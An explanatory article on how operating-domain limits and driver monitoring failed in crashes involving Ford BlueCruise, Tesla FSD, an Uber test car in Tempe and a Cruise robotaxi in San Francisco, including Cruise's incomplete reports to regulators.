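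In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es being driven hands-free hit stationary cars at night. Both were on Blue Zone roads, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). On 24 February, one was travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. On 3 March, the other was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia when it hit a car that had stopped behind a broken-down one. The drivers of both the stopped car and the broken-down car died. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

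The geofence worked as Ford designed it. It kept hands-free driving away from crossing trucks, the hazard at Williston and Delray Beach, but cars also break down on motorways. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles it has not detected moving, because at long range its sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. Automatic emergency braking was on in both Fords, but the company told investigators that it would not expect current technology to reach the confidence level needed to react in such conditions. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

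Between 65 and 80 mph, hands-free BlueCruise was therefore running in conditions Ford allowed, on roads Ford had chosen, with a cruise control that would not slow for a stationary car. Ford allowed the system to run in situations it could not handle without a driver. Ford can reply that at Level 2 the driver has to deal with whatever the sensors miss. A spokesperson pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ, and the NTSB gave the drivers' failure to respond as the main cause of both crashes. On that argument, though, the safety of a geofenced system still depends on whether the driver is watching, and Ford's monitoring missed the distraction in both crashes.

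BlueCruise's camera treated a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count. In the last half-minute before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked away from the road for a total of 14 to 20 seconds. He received two alerts before the final five seconds. In those five seconds, he looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, then 1.6, then 1.0, with brief glances at the road that added up to one second, and the software rated him attentive.

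Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, uses a stricter measure for cars that seek its top ratings. It expects the car to warn drivers once they have looked away for a total of ten seconds out of thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver would probably have triggered that warning, unless he had looked ahead for two seconds.

In the Philadelphia crash, the software recorded that the driver was looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash. A photograph from the car's camera shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. When the NTSB had someone hold a phone there in an identical car, the software classed looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. The driver was also impaired by alcohol, which the camera was not designed to detect.

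The Philadelphia crash also shows that a map can miss temporary changes to a road. Roadworks had lowered the speed limit to 45 mph, but Ford's map still had the normal 55 mph limit. They had also narrowed the lanes to 11 feet, which was still wide enough for a Blue Zone. The car had a feature that reads speed signs and adjusts the cruising speed, but drivers did not have to use it with BlueCruise. Even if the driver had used it, she could have set it to allow 20 mph over the limit, or 65 mph through the roadworks. A geofence that excludes roads by type doesn't respond to temporary changes unless the maker adds a rule for them.

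The NTSB still called the geofence a beneficial safeguard. It asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, to restrict speeding according to what the system can handle, and to count repeated short distractions. It also asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. Shepardson reported that NTSB board member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

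### A limit that depends on the cameras

Tesla has gone in the opposite direction. In its recall report, Tesla says Autosteer is for controlled-access highways unless it is operating with a feature called Autosteer on City Streets. That feature is part of the package Tesla now sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which follows a route, changes lanes and handles junctions while the driver watches. FSD is meant to handle crossing traffic and traffic lights, so there is no longer a reason to restrict it to controlled-access highways.

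This has some merit. Road type is only a rough guide to difficulty, as the San Antonio crash shows, and a system that can really handle junctions should not need a rule against them. But FSD still depends on visibility. Tesla began removing the forward radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and relying on cameras, so in low sun, fog or dust the software has to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver early enough to take over.

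A visibility limit is harder to enforce than a geofence. A car can check its position on a map before it lets the driver switch the system on, and that check doesn't depend on how well the cameras are working. Visibility can change within seconds, and the software judges it from the same images that glare or fog has degraded. The software may therefore miss both a hazard and the loss of visibility that hid it.

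Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature, which moves a car through a car park at walking pace with nobody at the wheel, has already had this problem. In at least two crashes, it drove into parked vehicles because it had not detected snow on its cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that Tesla issued six updates, several to detect blocked cameras. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2026 without a recall because the damage was minor and nobody had been hurt, but said that closing it was not a finding that the feature had no defect.

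In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD after four crashes in poor visibility. By spring 2026 it had found nine such crashes, including one that killed someone and another that injured someone, and had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars. It is examining why FSD failed to warn drivers when sun glare, fog or other ordinary conditions had blinded the cameras.

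NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information on 2 July 2026, with a deadline of 12 August, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's. The agency asked for records related to an internal Tesla document about radar, which may show what the company knew about the weaknesses of a camera-only system. It also asked about a 2024 change that turned the alert for degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its sound. If drivers are the last safeguard when the cameras fail, a silent yellow alert gives them less chance of noticing in time. The investigation could still end with or without a recall.

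NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic-law violations in October 2025. It initially covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports of violations, including 14 crashes in which 23 people were injured, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, the stage before an engineering analysis. In July 2026, Condon's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) still gave the figure as 58 incidents.

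A map or a visibility check might not have prevented the red-light crashes, because junctions are within FSD's domain and a camera can have a clear view of a traffic light that the software misreads or ignores. Tesla would have to make the software better at obeying traffic lights, or stop offering FSD where there are traffic lights. Otherwise the driver has to notice the mistake in the second or two before the car enters the junction.

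Establishing whether the system or the driver was in control can require an investigation. In June 2026, a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that FSD was on, but Condon reports that the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths from federal records. Those records are so heavily redacted that it is unclear how much the public can learn from them.

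## Why did Uber's test car kill a pedestrian on its approved route?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. The car was inside its declared domain. Uber had mapped the route and allowed testing at that speed and at night, and the weather was dry. But the car's software was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The only person on board was looking down at a phone streaming a television show.

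### A car within its limits

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with an automated driving system that Uber was still developing. Staff mapped each route by driving it manually while the sensors recorded the kerbs, lane markings, signals and buildings. The software would start only on a mapped route, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, and it kept comparing sensor data with the map so that the car could not leave the route. Operators were responsible for the other limits, such as not testing in heavy rain.

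| Condition | Uber's limit in Tempe | At the time of the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Mapped test routes | On a mapped 11.2-mile loop |
| Type of road | Urban and rural roads, but not highways | City street |
| Speed | Up to 45 mph | Just under 45 mph, falling to 39 mph at impact |
| Weather | No heavy rain or snow | No rain or snow |
| Road surface | Dry or wet, without lying snow | Dry |
| Light | Day, twilight or night | Night, with street lighting |

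The car met every condition, and the route was a familiar one. Uber's fleet had already driven it about 50,000 times.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions, known as its tracking history. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. If it could not identify an object, it labelled it "other" and predicted that it would stay where it was. The tracking history could correct these predictions, but whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the history from before the change.

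The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software classified Herzberg as she crossed from left to right.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
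| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

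The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, when she was about 350 feet away. Her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but each time the software changed her label, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. Even when it briefly kept the same label, it expected a vehicle or a bicycle to travel along the lane, not across it. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

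Uber had also limited how the software could brake. It defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, the software held off braking for one second in an emergency while it checked that the hazard was real or the operator took over. If the software could still avoid the collision after that second, it braked up to its limit. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

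The operator was supposed to handle emergencies, but the software gave no alert when the one-second delay began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. The car had slowed somewhat by then, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

Removing the delay would probably not have saved Herzberg. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and only 1.2 seconds were left. If the car had started braking immediately within those limits, it would still have reached her at about 35 mph. To avoid her, it would have had to predict her path earlier or brake much harder.

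### Pedestrians the software did not expect

The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not assume by default that a person away from a crosswalk might want to cross. It could still detect some of these pedestrians, and if it had consistently labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, it might have predicted from her movement that she would cross. But it never labelled her a pedestrian.

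Uber had good reason to expect people to cross outside crosswalks on the route. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, although the NTSB's analysis says "occasionally". Uber also trained operators with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians, preparing them for a situation it had not designed the software to handle. At the crash site, the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and brick paving on the central reservation looked like a path, although signs told people not to cross. In a statement attached to the NTSB's report, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, noted that over 70% of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections and nearly 75% in darkness.

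The domain therefore included situations the system could not handle. Uber allowed the car to drive at up to 45 mph on city streets at night, but had not built it to anticipate one of the most common ways pedestrians die on such streets.

If a domain includes scenarios as well as roads and weather, the car arguably left its domain when Herzberg stepped into the road. Uber referred to scenarios in a safety report published after the crash, saying that its operators take over in "a scenario that is not included in the current ODD", such as a blocked road, according to AASHTO Journal's *Uber Issues Safety Report in Hopes of Restarting Driverless Vehicle Testing*.

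That definition doesn't fit the limits Uber had set in Tempe, which did not mention pedestrians. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* explains that the federal guidance in force at the time also treated the ODD separately from the detection of objects and events. The definition would also be of little practical use, because the software could not recognise the jaywalker and so had no way to detect that it was leaving a domain that excluded jaywalkers.

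Herzberg also contributed to the crash by crossing illegally in front of an approaching car, and the NTSB thought methamphetamine had possibly impaired her perception and judgement. But a developer testing in a city has to expect some people to break the rules or misjudge traffic.

A better defence of Uber is that this was a test car. Developers test on public roads partly to find out what their systems cannot do, so a test car's operating domain will often include situations it cannot handle. The NTSB accepted that a system under development will have errors and limitations, and held that the danger therefore depends on what else is in place to catch its mistakes.

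### The protections Uber had removed

The XC90 came with Volvo's City Safety system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of an impending collision, and then brake automatically. Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies, so either could misread the other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

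After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. With City Safety on and no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Uber's software detected the emergency only 0.2 seconds after Volvo's system would have started braking, so Volvo's advantage probably came mostly from braking hard straight away. Slowing down could give her time to walk clear, so the car did not have to stop completely.

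Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant pace. But a physical test gave a similar result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Together, the two results make it likely that City Safety would have given Herzberg a much better chance, though neither proves that it would have saved her.

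The incompatibility could also be fixed. By December 2018, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority when both tried to brake.

Uber had also removed a human safeguard. Its test cars originally carried two people, one in the driver's seat to watch the road and another beside them to record anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It had installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and with one person per car it could run more cars.

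The tablet reduced the work, but the remaining operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use it. The second person had also helped watch the road and, as the NTSB noted, reminded the driver of what the job required. A colleague in the next seat would have made it harder for the operator to watch television while driving.

### The operator and her supervisors

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had completed the loop 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and banned them from using hand-held phones. Streaming records show that a television programme played on Vasquez's account throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction then.

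The NTSB used video from inside the car to measure where the operator was looking. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of Mill Avenue during the first lap. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She last looked down six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked only afterwards.

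An attentive driver would probably have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and hard braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car spotted a colleague with a bicycle and similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test overestimates how far away a driver would have seen Herzberg. But investigators also found that the street was much better lit than it looks in the car's video.

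Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat, so Uber could check what its operators were doing. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber could not supply records showing whether or when it had checked for phone use. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

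The few checks Uber made should have prompted more. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Vasquez was therefore not the first to break it, though most of these cases came from reports and so do not show how common phone use was. Under Uber's rules, using a phone at the wheel was grounds for dismissal, but the company dismissed only nine of the 18 and retrained the others.

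The NTSB traced these lapses to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people and had a technical team working on system safety, but it had no operational safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations had to act as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. Uber also applied its drug-testing policy for operators inconsistently and never tested Vasquez, even after the crash. Drugs and fatigue on her part played no role, but the NTSB took the inconsistent testing as further evidence that Uber did not enforce its own rules.

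The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). If she completed probation, the conviction could be reduced from a felony to a misdemeanour. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal.

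The same article questions whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. But Uber had told her to watch the road throughout, not to wait for an alert, and she would have had time to brake if she had been watching. Uber was also responsible, because it had made her the main safeguard in an emergency and then hardly checked whether she was paying attention.

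### Would a narrower domain have prevented the death?

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018 with a much narrower domain. It limited its cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh offices. They would run only in daylight on weekdays and not in bad weather, according to the Associated Press's *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018).

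The Tempe crash happened on a Sunday night on a road with a 45 mph speed limit. If Uber had already been enforcing the restrictions it adopted later, the car would not have been driving itself on Mill Avenue at that time, and the crash would almost certainly not have happened.

The same failure could still have occurred within the new limits, because people also cross 25 mph streets in daylight. Daylight would have made Herzberg easier for an operator to see, but it would have made little difference to the lidar, which supplied most of the changing labels and uses its own laser light. The old software would still have discarded her tracking history each time the label changed.

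A lower speed would have helped more, but perhaps not enough to prevent the collision. Even if the old software had started braking at once, with the same 1.2 seconds' notice at 25 mph, its braking limits would have left the car moving at about 14 mph when it reached her path. The software would therefore probably have treated the situation as an emergency and delayed braking for a second, and the car would have hit her at close to 25 mph unless the operator intervened. She would still have been more likely to survive at that speed, and an attentive operator would have needed less distance to stop.

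Uber could not have solved the problem by adding "no jaywalkers" to the declaration either, because a geofence cannot stop people from stepping into the streets where the car is allowed to drive. Excluding every street where someone might do so would leave very little of a city to test in.

Besides narrowing the domain, Uber put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also changed the software to account for jaywalking, keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and brake hard in an emergency without the one-second delay, even when braking could only soften the impact.

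Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. The newer version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking early enough to avoid her. The street, the darkness and the car's initial speed were unchanged, so in this simulation better software prevented the collision without any change to the domain. But Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, so the result is weak evidence about situations they had not yet thought of. In those situations, limiting the car to low speeds on a small loop at least reduces how many people it can meet and how hard it can hit them.

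## Why did a Cruise robotaxi drag a pedestrian after it had stopped?

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi, which had no passengers or safety driver, ran her over and stopped, then drove about another 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Its software had recorded the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed it to pull over after a side impact. The woman survived with severe injuries.

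Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash. Cruise (2024) filed their findings with a state regulator. Stanford CIS (2024) criticised Exponent's analysis as heavily redacted and described the firm as known for working with defendants. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines in the two reports and drew harsher conclusions. Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, had no access to the data beyond those reports.

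### Was the car within its permit?

To sell driverless rides, Cruise needed the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to approve its operational design domain and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to authorise its passenger service. The first CPUC permit, issued in June 2022, allowed paid rides only from 10 p.m. each night, so it would not have covered one at the time of the crash. The DMV approved a wider domain on 15 December 2022, according to a letter from Cruise (2022) asking the CPUC to do the same. The CPUC agreed on 10 August 2023, less than eight weeks before the crash.

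| Condition | First CPUC permit | Permit in force | At the time of the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Selected San Francisco streets | All of San Francisco | 5th and Market Streets |
| Hours | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Any time | 9:29 p.m. |
| Top speed | 30 mph | 35 mph | 19.1 mph |
| Weather | No heavy rain, fog or smoke; no hail, sleet or snow | As approved by the DMV | No weather problem reported |

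The car was within its limits on area, hours and speed. Whether it was within its weather limits is slightly less certain, because the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) relies on the DMV-approved domain without listing those limits. But Koopman notes that neither report Cruise commissioned mentions environmental conditions as a factor. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) for driverless testing confirms that the car was running under Cruise's deployment permit, and does not cite any breach of the company's operating conditions.

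The hours in the first permit would not necessarily have kept the car off the road. Before the August decision, Cruise could already offer free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any time, according to the CPUC (2023). The same crash could also have happened an hour later, within those hours.

### From the first impact to the final stop

The Cruise car and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car nearer the kerb. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, and its driver later fled.

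The times below are relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the Cruise car's lane | About 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves that lane | About 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently | About 17.6 mph |
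| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation triggers a fault response | Starts to slow |
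| 8.8 | It stops for the last time | 0 |

The software first identified the woman as a pedestrian more than 38 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. It tracked her until the Nissan hit her, then lost her as she tumbled over its bonnet and roof. When the Cruise car finally braked, the software was reacting to an unidentified object in the car's lane.

### How the software chose to pull over

Cruise's software responded to a collision according to its estimated severity, which depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. A frontal impact with a pedestrian would have led to an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software used a less drastic response, called an outermost lane stop, which moved the car to the edge of the road.

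The software worked out where the impact had occurred from the woman's tracked position just before the collision. By then she was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors could detect only one leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software placed her at the side of the car.

The software's failure to keep identifying her as a pedestrian did not affect this choice, because Cruise had programmed it to treat anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a possible person after a collision. This precaution was sensible, but Cruise's rules still allowed the car to pull over after hitting a possible person if the impact was on the side.

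An error in Cruise's map also contributed. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was meant to take it, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software looked for somewhere else to stop. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite misreading the impact.

Pulling over is often the right response to an ordinary fault. If a sensor fails in moving traffic, leaving the lane reduces the chance that another vehicle will hit the car and clears the way for buses and ambulances. Cruise ranked malfunctions on a five-step scale by how much driving ability the car had left. At the mildest level, the car could keep working for the day. At the third, it would pull over to a safe place at the side of the road, and at the fifth, it could only stop in its lane.

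The car could still drive on 2 October, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed to the crash. The danger arose because the pedestrian was under the car and the software had not located her there. Moving in any direction could injure her further. The pullover was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but the car had already stopped at 1.78 seconds, and moving again greatly increased the risk to her.

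The drag ended early because the software made another misdiagnosis. The woman's body was obstructing the car, so its wheels turned at different rates. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software interpreted this as a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A camera on the left side captured her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them, but it did not identify them or connect them to the collision.

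Exponent's published analysis does not fully explain why Cruise wanted a car to move after a collision. Koopman suggests that the company may have been responding to complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic. San Francisco had told the CPUC that 911 callers reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between late May and the end of 2022, most involving Cruise. City officials had good reason to want stranded cars moved, especially those blocking fire engines or trams.

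Koopman argues that after hitting what might have been a person, the car should at least have waited for a remote operator. Cruise's operators in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, but by then it was already dragging the pedestrian. Waiting would have blocked one lane for a little longer. Cars would rarely have had to wait like this, since Cruise counted this as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, though false alarms and minor contacts would add some stops. The operator would also have needed to see around and under the car, because the first video Cruise's system sent showed only the collision.

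Exponent and Koopman largely agree on this point. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Koopman proposes that the software should locate every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be underneath, before it moves the car. A permit that lists streets, hours and speeds cannot enforce this condition, because the software can fail to meet it anywhere and at any time.

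### Could it have avoided hitting her?

Cruise said publicly that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent concluded only that the collision "may not have been avoidable". Koopman disagrees, because Exponent itself calculated that the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking when the pedestrian landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The software started braking about half a second later and had slowed the car by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

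This argument is weak on its own because it leaves no time for the software to recognise what has happened. In a shorter paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) accepts that some delay may be unavoidable, but points out that even slightly earlier braking would probably have reduced the pedestrian's injuries.

There is a stronger case that the software should have responded before she reached the Cruise car's lane. The Nissan hit her in view of the Cruise car's cameras, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. At its recorded speeds, the Cruise car still had about 75 feet to travel before hitting her, and Exponent's calculation implies that it needed only about 21.5 feet to stop. Exponent nevertheless wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's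 braking figures, although the redacted parts of its analysis may explain it.

The software had enough information to predict a collision between the Nissan and the woman even earlier. It had calculated paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, because Cruise had not designed it to check whether they might hit each other.

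Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating while she was in front of it. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane, its speed rose from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down or take other care when approaching someone in a crosswalk, and Koopman thinks this probably applies whatever the signal shows. If the car had held 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been 40 feet away when she landed there, by a rough calculation from the published speeds. It could have stopped in time even with the same half-second delay.

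Exponent's defence relies mainly on comparing the car with human drivers. It estimated that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. A driver who first reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian would probably have stopped too late. Some drivers might have slowed down when they saw her stranded in traffic nearly two seconds earlier, but others would have assumed she was no longer in their way.

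The disagreement is partly about whether to judge the robotaxi by the standard of an ordinary driver. An ordinary driver might well have hit the woman, as Exponent argues. But a robotaxi that had tracked both her and the Nissan could have avoided her without unrealistic braking, so Cruise's word "unavoidably" is too strong. Police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault for the original collision and also cited the woman for a violation, but neither of them contributed to the Cruise car moving again after it stopped.

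### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's early public account did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, probably because the company's leaders did not yet know. At 12:53 a.m. on 3 October, the company issued a statement blaming the Nissan. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues in an internal channel that the car had moved after stopping, apparently with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees knew by the time Cruise began briefing officials that morning, but nobody corrected the statement.

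Cruise employees planned to show officials a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself". They did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian unless someone asked. In at least three meetings, internet problems probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly.

| Recipient | On 3 October | Later |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Saw a faulty video stream in a meeting; received the full video that afternoon, but a written report omitted the drag | Second report on 11 October also omitted it; report of 2 November included it |
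| California DMV | Met Cruise staff, who did not mention the drag | Received the full video on 13 October |
| CPUC | Spoke to Cruise by phone | Received the full video on 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials | Saw the full video and asked about the drag | Already informed |
| Journalists | Saw a video that ended before the Cruise car hit her | Cruise never told them about the drag |

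City officials noticed that the car had dragged the pedestrian once they had a working video, but they had no power to suspend Cruise's permits. NHTSA had the video within hours, so Cruise did not withhold all the evidence from federal investigators, but its written reports to them were incomplete. An agency should not have to discover the most serious part of a crash by watching a video closely.

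The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, but Cruise employees said they had played the full video. An internal forensic review could not determine which account was correct. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that the employees had played the full video or tried to, but the firm had not interviewed any regulators.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. But Koopman cites the firm's report of staff feeling they had "dodged a bullet" when regulators did not notice the drag. Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission of the drag from the first report to NHTSA partly to a paralegal working with little oversight, but messages show that Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director had approved a draft that did not mention the drag.

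Cruise also kept carrying passengers in cars running the same software while it was still working out why the car had moved after stopping. On 3 October, safety and engineering staff raised the question of grounding the fleet, but chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided against it.

### Suspension, penalties and closure

On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) for commercial service gives two grounds: the cars were not safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Koopman thinks the suspension was arguably more a reaction to the missing information than to the crash. But the order also treats the pullover itself as a danger, because it suggested the cars might not respond safely to other incidents involving pedestrians. Cruise could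 still test with a safety driver, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), but it soon paused all its driving operations nationwide.

On 2 November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to update the collision software. Vogt resigned that month, and in December the company dismissed or parted with nine other people and cut its workforce by 24%. It reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. The CPUC had ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for withholding information and making misleading public comments. Cruise settled with the CPUC in 2024 for $112,500.

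NHTSA's consent order in September 2024 imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise for the incomplete crash reports. It also required Cruise to report the scope of its operations, including the number of vehicles and whether they had safety drivers, and to set benchmarks that would require it to scale back those operations. This went further than correcting one piece of software, because poor performance could limit where or how much the company drove.

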